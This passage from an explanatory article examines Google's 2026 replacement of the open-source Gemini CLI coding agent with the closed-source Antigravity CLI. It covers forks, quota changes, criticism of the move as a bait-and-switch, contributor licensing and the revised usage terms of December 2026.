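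Qwen Code offers better evidence, since it had already stopped taking Google's updates and then lost its free tier in April. Alibaba still went from version 0.16.1 in May to 0.23.2 in September, and downloads in October averaged 40 per cent of the busiest week. That counts against the strong form of the pessimistic view, that a fork is worthless without free model use. It doesn't count for much against the weaker form, because Alibaba both develops the program and sells access to the models it promotes. An independent project has no such income, and LLxprt Code's size suggests that this limits growth.

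Users could escape this dependence by running models themselves. Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder under Apache 2.0 too, with open weights, so anyone can download the trained model. Neither Google nor Alibaba can withdraw that combination of harness and model. But somebody still has to buy the hardware to run it. Willison reports that one developer ran a compressed version of the largest Qwen3-Coder on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, where it used 272 gigabytes and produced 24 tokens a second. Smaller models run on cheaper machines but do somewhat worse. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out in a terminal, Qwen Code scored 37.5 per cent with the large model and 31.3 per cent with one about a sixteenth of the size.

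The second reading is mostly wrong for a developer who can accept that loss, since they only have to pay for a computer, but it is mostly right for one who wants the best available model. The licence gave that developer a program that works with several companies' models. This makes it easier to switch companies, though they still have to pay whichever one they choose.

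## Why Google replaced it, and what critics say

By the spring of 2026 Google offered several coding agents that did similar work. Gemini CLI overlapped most with Jules and with Antigravity, the product that replaced it.

### Jules, Gemini CLI and Antigravity

Jules works on Google's servers. A developer connects a GitHub project and describes a task, such as updating an old library. Jules copies the code to a virtual machine, draws up a plan, makes the changes and returns them as a pull request, which the developer can merge or reject. Gemini CLI edits files on the developer's own machine while the developer watches. Because Jules works on a copy, it can't overwrite the originals the way Gemini CLI overwrote Gupta's files, but the developer may not notice a mistake until the finished change arrives.

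Google first showed Jules in December 2024, opened a public beta in May 2025 and ended the beta that August. In October 2025 it connected Jules to Gemini CLI through an extension. Users could type "/jules" followed by a task, and Jules would work on it in the background, leaving the terminal free.

Antigravity began in November 2025 as a code editor built around agents. In May 2026 Google added a desktop application, Antigravity 2.0, and a terminal program, Antigravity CLI. Google's *Accelerating Development with Antigravity CLI* describes it as a lightweight way to use the same agent, which can edit several files, call tools and keep a conversation history. Gemini CLI could already do these things, so Google now had two terminal agents that did much the same job.

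### The announcement and the cut-off

Google announced on 19 May 2026 that it would move most Gemini CLI users to its replacement. It did so in Lyalin and Mullen's *An important update* (2026), the Developers Blog post that also gave the adoption figures. Dmitry Lyalin managed the product, and Taylor Mullen, an engineer, had co-written the launch post eleven months earlier.

Antigravity CLI was available to everyone that day. Thirty days later, on 18 June, Google removed the option to log in to Gemini CLI with a personal account, free or paid, but business licences and paid API keys kept working. The consumer version of Code Assist for GitHub, which reviews proposed code changes, stopped accepting new installations the same day and was due to stop reviewing on 17 July, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini CLI and Code Assist shut down for consumers this week*.

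Jules was not on the list of products to close, and Lyalin and Mullen did not mention it.

Subscribers to the paid personal plans, Pro and Ultra, lost access along with free users, while customers with business licences or metered use kept it. This makes it hard to explain the closure purely as an end to free use.

### Google's reasons

Lyalin and Mullen argued that in 2025 a developer typically gave one agent one task and waited, but by 2026 developers needed several agents that communicate and split up a problem. Antigravity CLI can run a large code restructuring in the background while other agents research separate questions, and the developer can keep typing.

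Google also wanted a single harness. Antigravity CLI and the desktop application share one, so an improvement to the agent reaches both. This also helps with security, because a company with two harnesses has to check both for a fault like the one Tracebit found, and may have to write the fix twice. A team that maintains only one harness can examine it more thoroughly, although a fault in it can affect every product.

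Speed was another reason. Google wrote the new program in Go, which compiles to a standalone executable, while Gemini CLI needs the Node.js runtime. Lyalin and Mullen called the result "snappier and more responsive" but published no measurements. A Go program probably starts faster and uses less memory, but it can't make the model answer sooner, and most of the time in a long task is presumably spent waiting for the model.

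The multi-agent argument is weaker than it first looks, because Gemini CLI already had subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task), and Lyalin and Mullen listed them among the features Antigravity CLI would keep. Sharing a harness is a better argument, but it doesn't explain why Google chose the closed one. Code Assist's agent mode in VS Code already ran on Gemini CLI, so an open harness could serve more than one product. Lyalin and Mullen gave no reason for leaving the new source unpublished. Alibaba had by then built a rival from the old harness, which may have made another open release less appealing, but that is a guess.

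Google admitted that Antigravity CLI would lack some features at first, but said it kept the ones Google considered most critical: subagents, extensions (now called plugins), skills (written instructions for specialised tasks) and hooks (which run a developer's own scripts at set points in the agent's work). A user soon reported a gap on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Antigravity CLI & API model availability*. The user wrote software for the older Gemini 2.5 models and could select them in Gemini CLI with an API key, but could not find them in Antigravity CLI. The user asked whether Google meant people to keep using Gemini CLI until the missing models arrived.

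Terminal Trove's *Antigravity CLI* lists a score of 64.5 per cent for the replacement on Terminal-Bench 4.1 in late October 2026, using the Gemini 4 Carbon model, which put it fourth. That is a respectable result, but it reflects both the harness and a much newer model, so it is weak evidence about whether changing the harness helped.

### The charge of bait and switch

FOSS Force, which covers open-source software, complained that Google was once again abandoning a product. It had liked Gemini CLI enough to use it to check another AI service's answers. The blog VibeCodeHQ (2026) wrote that The Register, The New Stack and several newsletters presented the closure as an "open-source bait-and-switch".

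The strongest criticism is that Google invited outsiders to inspect and improve an openly licensed program, gave away enough model use to make it part of their daily work, and then moved most users to a program whose code they cannot read or change. Hundreds of outsiders had contributed to the original. Vigliarolo's *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI* (2026), The Register's report of 20 May, says the replacement's GitHub page held a change log, a README and an animated picture of the tool. Users had 30 days to move their scripts and settings.

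Closing the source also creates practical problems. Researchers can still test attacks on a closed program, as Tracebit did with Claude, but they can't read the check they are trying to defeat, as Tracebit could with Gemini CLI. Google provides no FreeBSD version, and users can't compile one without the source. In the forum thread *Google antigravity-cli*, a user explains how to run the Linux version through emulation, which requires turning off its sandbox.

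Critics disagreed about what mattered most. VibeCodeHQ counted over a thousand replies to Google's announcement on GitHub and thought the main grievance was contributed work ending up in a closed product, not price. Vigliarolo read the comments and found that much of the anger was about usage limits. Both may be right, since contributors and people who only wanted free requests had different things to lose.

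### Were the new limits really 20 requests a day?

Some blogs reported that free users of Antigravity CLI got 20 requests a day, down from 1,000. That is enough for twenty tasks of any length if a request means one message typed by the user, but only one task that takes twelve calls if it means one call to the model.

The figure of a flat 20 a day is doubtful. Lyalin and Mullen gave no number, and the figure doesn't fit well with what users reported. In the Hacker News discussion *Gemini CLI will stop working from June 18, 2026*, one commenter noted that Antigravity CLI was moving to weekly limits, whereas Gemini CLI's had been daily, and another warned that a used-up quota did not refill for a week. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, however, mentions a common complaint that Antigravity used up the daily quota of a $100-a-month Ultra subscription in minutes. Google may have applied both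 kinds of limit, or different ones to different plans.

There is better evidence that the limits became much tighter for heavy users. Vigliarolo found several people who had hit a weekly quota after a couple of requests. In another forum thread, *Is it possible to keep gemini-cli without merging it with antigravity-cli?*, a Pro subscriber wrote that the limits allowed 30 to 60 minutes of work. Someone whose quota lasts all week has no reason to post about it, so these complaints can't show what a typical user got. Still, they come from several places and from both paying and free users.

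A change in how Google measures usage might explain some of this. Gemini CLI's allowance was based on the number of requests, regardless of their token count. If the new quota depends on tokens or computing time, one typed instruction can use up a large part of it. A forum user who replied to the Pro subscriber suspected that the arrival of the Gemini 3.5 Flash model was the cause.

### Did the licence promise access?

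Google broke no promise in the Apache licence, which never covered access to its models. Outsiders kept every right to the code that they had before 18 June. Lyalin wrote on GitHub that the repository would stay under Apache 2.0 "with no changes", Vigliarolo reports. Mullen and Salva had also presented the free allowance as an offer for a preview period.

The accusation of bait and switch, though, ordinarily implies that the seller never intended to honour the first offer. A change of strategy fits the facts better. Google ran the free tier for almost a year and launched Antigravity five months into it, and nothing in the public record suggests that Google planned the closure from the start.

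Critics can fairly say that Google encouraged people to rely on the offer and then gave them little time to adjust. Thirty days is more than Alibaba gave when it ended Qwen Code's free tier two days after first cutting it, but it is short for a developer who has built an extension or scripts around the tool, and especially for a subscriber who was paying for higher limits.

### Does business support undercut the case for one product?

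Lyalin and Mullen wrote that Google could serve users best by focusing on a single product. In the same post, they promised to keep supporting Gemini CLI for businesses, with the latest models and other updates. Google has apparently kept that promise, so it still maintains two terminal agents.

Gemini CLI's version numbers, a rough guide to how much work continues, have kept rising at about one minor version a week. Between 25 July 2025 and 24 April 2026 it went from 0.1.14 to 0.39.1, which is 38 minor versions in 39 weeks. By 15 November Google was testing nightly builds of 0.70.0, another 31 in just over 29 weeks. A version can contain a lot of new work or hardly any, and Lyalin's GitHub post mentioned only new models, bug fixes and security fixes, so Google may well have moved most of its developers to Antigravity. Either way, it had to keep the old harness working.

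Once Google had decided to do that, letting Pro and Ultra subscribers log in as well would have taken fairly little extra programming. Google could have put both programs under one quota, as it already did with Gemini CLI and Code Assist, and the models would have cost the same whichever program a subscriber used. Google would still have had to answer more support requests and maintain a second login system, but that extra work seems too small to explain why paying subscribers had to leave. More likely, Google wanted to move consumers to the product it was promoting.

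Businesses have good reason to want a slower change. A company may have written policy rules for hundreds of employees and built Gemini CLI into its automated checks, and its contract may require continued service. The exception for businesses therefore doesn't show that the merger was a pretext, although it does mean the merger saved less work than the phrase "a single product" implies.

### Did Google reuse contributed code?

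Vigliarolo cites posts that accuse Google of using open-source contributions to improve a closed product, but does not present the accusation as fact. VibeCodeHQ repeats the complaint without pointing to any particular code.

Google probably didn't copy Gemini CLI's code directly into Antigravity CLI, because Gemini CLI is written mostly in TypeScript and Antigravity CLI is written in Go, which can't include TypeScript files as they stand. Google could have translated the code, or reused the parts that don't depend on the language, such as the instructions for the model. It clearly carried over some designs, since Antigravity CLI kept several features under their old names. Outsiders may have helped shape those features through bug reports and extensions as much as through code.

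Reusing the code in a closed product would probably have been legal, because Apache 2.0 allows it. Before Google merges their changes, outside developers also sign an agreement that lets Google sublicense their work. A contributor who objects to a company profiting this way would have needed a project that used a licence such as the GNU General Public License and required no such agreement.

The critics' complaint must therefore be about fairness. Contributors gave their time to a tool they could use themselves, and many can no longer use it on the same terms. That is true whether or not Antigravity CLI contains any of their code, which outsiders can't easily check because its source is unpublished.

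### Who can use what now

Google has kept adding to Antigravity. In October 2026, it built Antigravity into the Gemini app for macOS (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*). In November, it gave Ultra subscribers the Carbon model in Antigravity and previewed a feature in which a team of agents divides up a project and checks one another's work (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). This feature resembles what developers already needed in May, according to Lyalin and Mullen.

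| User | Gemini CLI | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Free personal account | No login since 18 June | Yes, with limits |
| AI Pro or Ultra subscriber | No login since 18 June; paid API key works | Yes, with higher limits |
| Code Assist Standard or Enterprise | Yes | Yes, through a Google Cloud project |
| Paid API key | Yes, billed by use | Yes |
| Unpaid AI Studio key | Worked in an October test, with a small daily quota | Personal login is the simpler route |

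An unpaid API key is the closest remaining option to the old free offer, though its daily quota is much smaller. *Explaining AI Studio* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI Studio as a free web tool that issues API keys. Lyalin and Mullen promised continued access only for paid keys, so Google could stop accepting unpaid ones without breaking that promise.

Pro and Ultra subscribers have a less obvious way back to Gemini CLI, through the monthly Google Cloud credits included in their plans. *Claim your Google Cloud Credits in Google AI Studio* (Muthukrishnan and Odoom, 2026) announced on 13 November that subscribers can now claim these credits inside AI Studio. *Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers can claim Google Cloud credits* (Nkosi, 2026) adds that claiming them produces a paid-tier API key, that the user must first prepay at least $5, and that unused credits last twelve months. Gemini CLI accepts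 paid keys, so a subscriber should be able to run it on these credits, though they would then pay by the token.

### The terms of December 2026

Many developers wanted to use their Gemini subscription in whatever harness they liked. On 20 November Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI Studio and the Gemini API at Google, answered one such request with "December 2nd we take the first step", but gave no details. The Japanese technology site すまほん!!, in *どれだけGeminiが賢くなってもAIオタクが避ける理由。ついに解消の可能性* (2026), took this as a hint that subscriptions might soon work in other companies' software. It also reported that many heavy users of agents found Antigravity so awkward that they stayed with Claude or Codex.

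The first scare was about account bans. On 28 November a developer posted a notice that Google had disabled his whole account, including Gmail, and others concluded that using Antigravity could get their accounts disabled too. They were wrong about the cause. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) reports that Google restored the account the next day and blamed automated security checks, which had reacted to a gifted trial on a long-unused account. But the fear was reasonable, because someone who loses a Google account may lose years of email and photographs, not just a coding tool, as with a Claude Code ban.

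Google rewrote Antigravity's terms on 1 December. A violation now costs the user access to Antigravity only, with a right to appeal, and Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, presents this as a response to the backlash. The new terms also permit some use from outside software. IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity为所有用户重置Gemini额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用AGY* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, sets out the boundary:

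- A developer may call the unmodified Antigravity harness from another agent, as a tool or subagent, or run Antigravity CLI in headless mode.
- A developer may not use Antigravity's login credentials directly in other software, modify or bypass the harness, turn it into a plain channel to the model, or share or resell a personal quota.

On the same day, Google reset every user's Gemini quota and removed two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon, from Antigravity to free computing power for the more popular Neon.

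These terms give subscribers only part of what they had asked for. Someone who prefers Qwen Code can have it start Antigravity CLI and hand over a task, but Google's closed harness then does the work and decides what to send to the model. Qwen Code cannot log in with the subscription and run the agent loop itself. A subscriber who modifies Antigravity's harness can also lose access to it, whereas anyone may modify Gemini CLI under its Apache 2.0 license.
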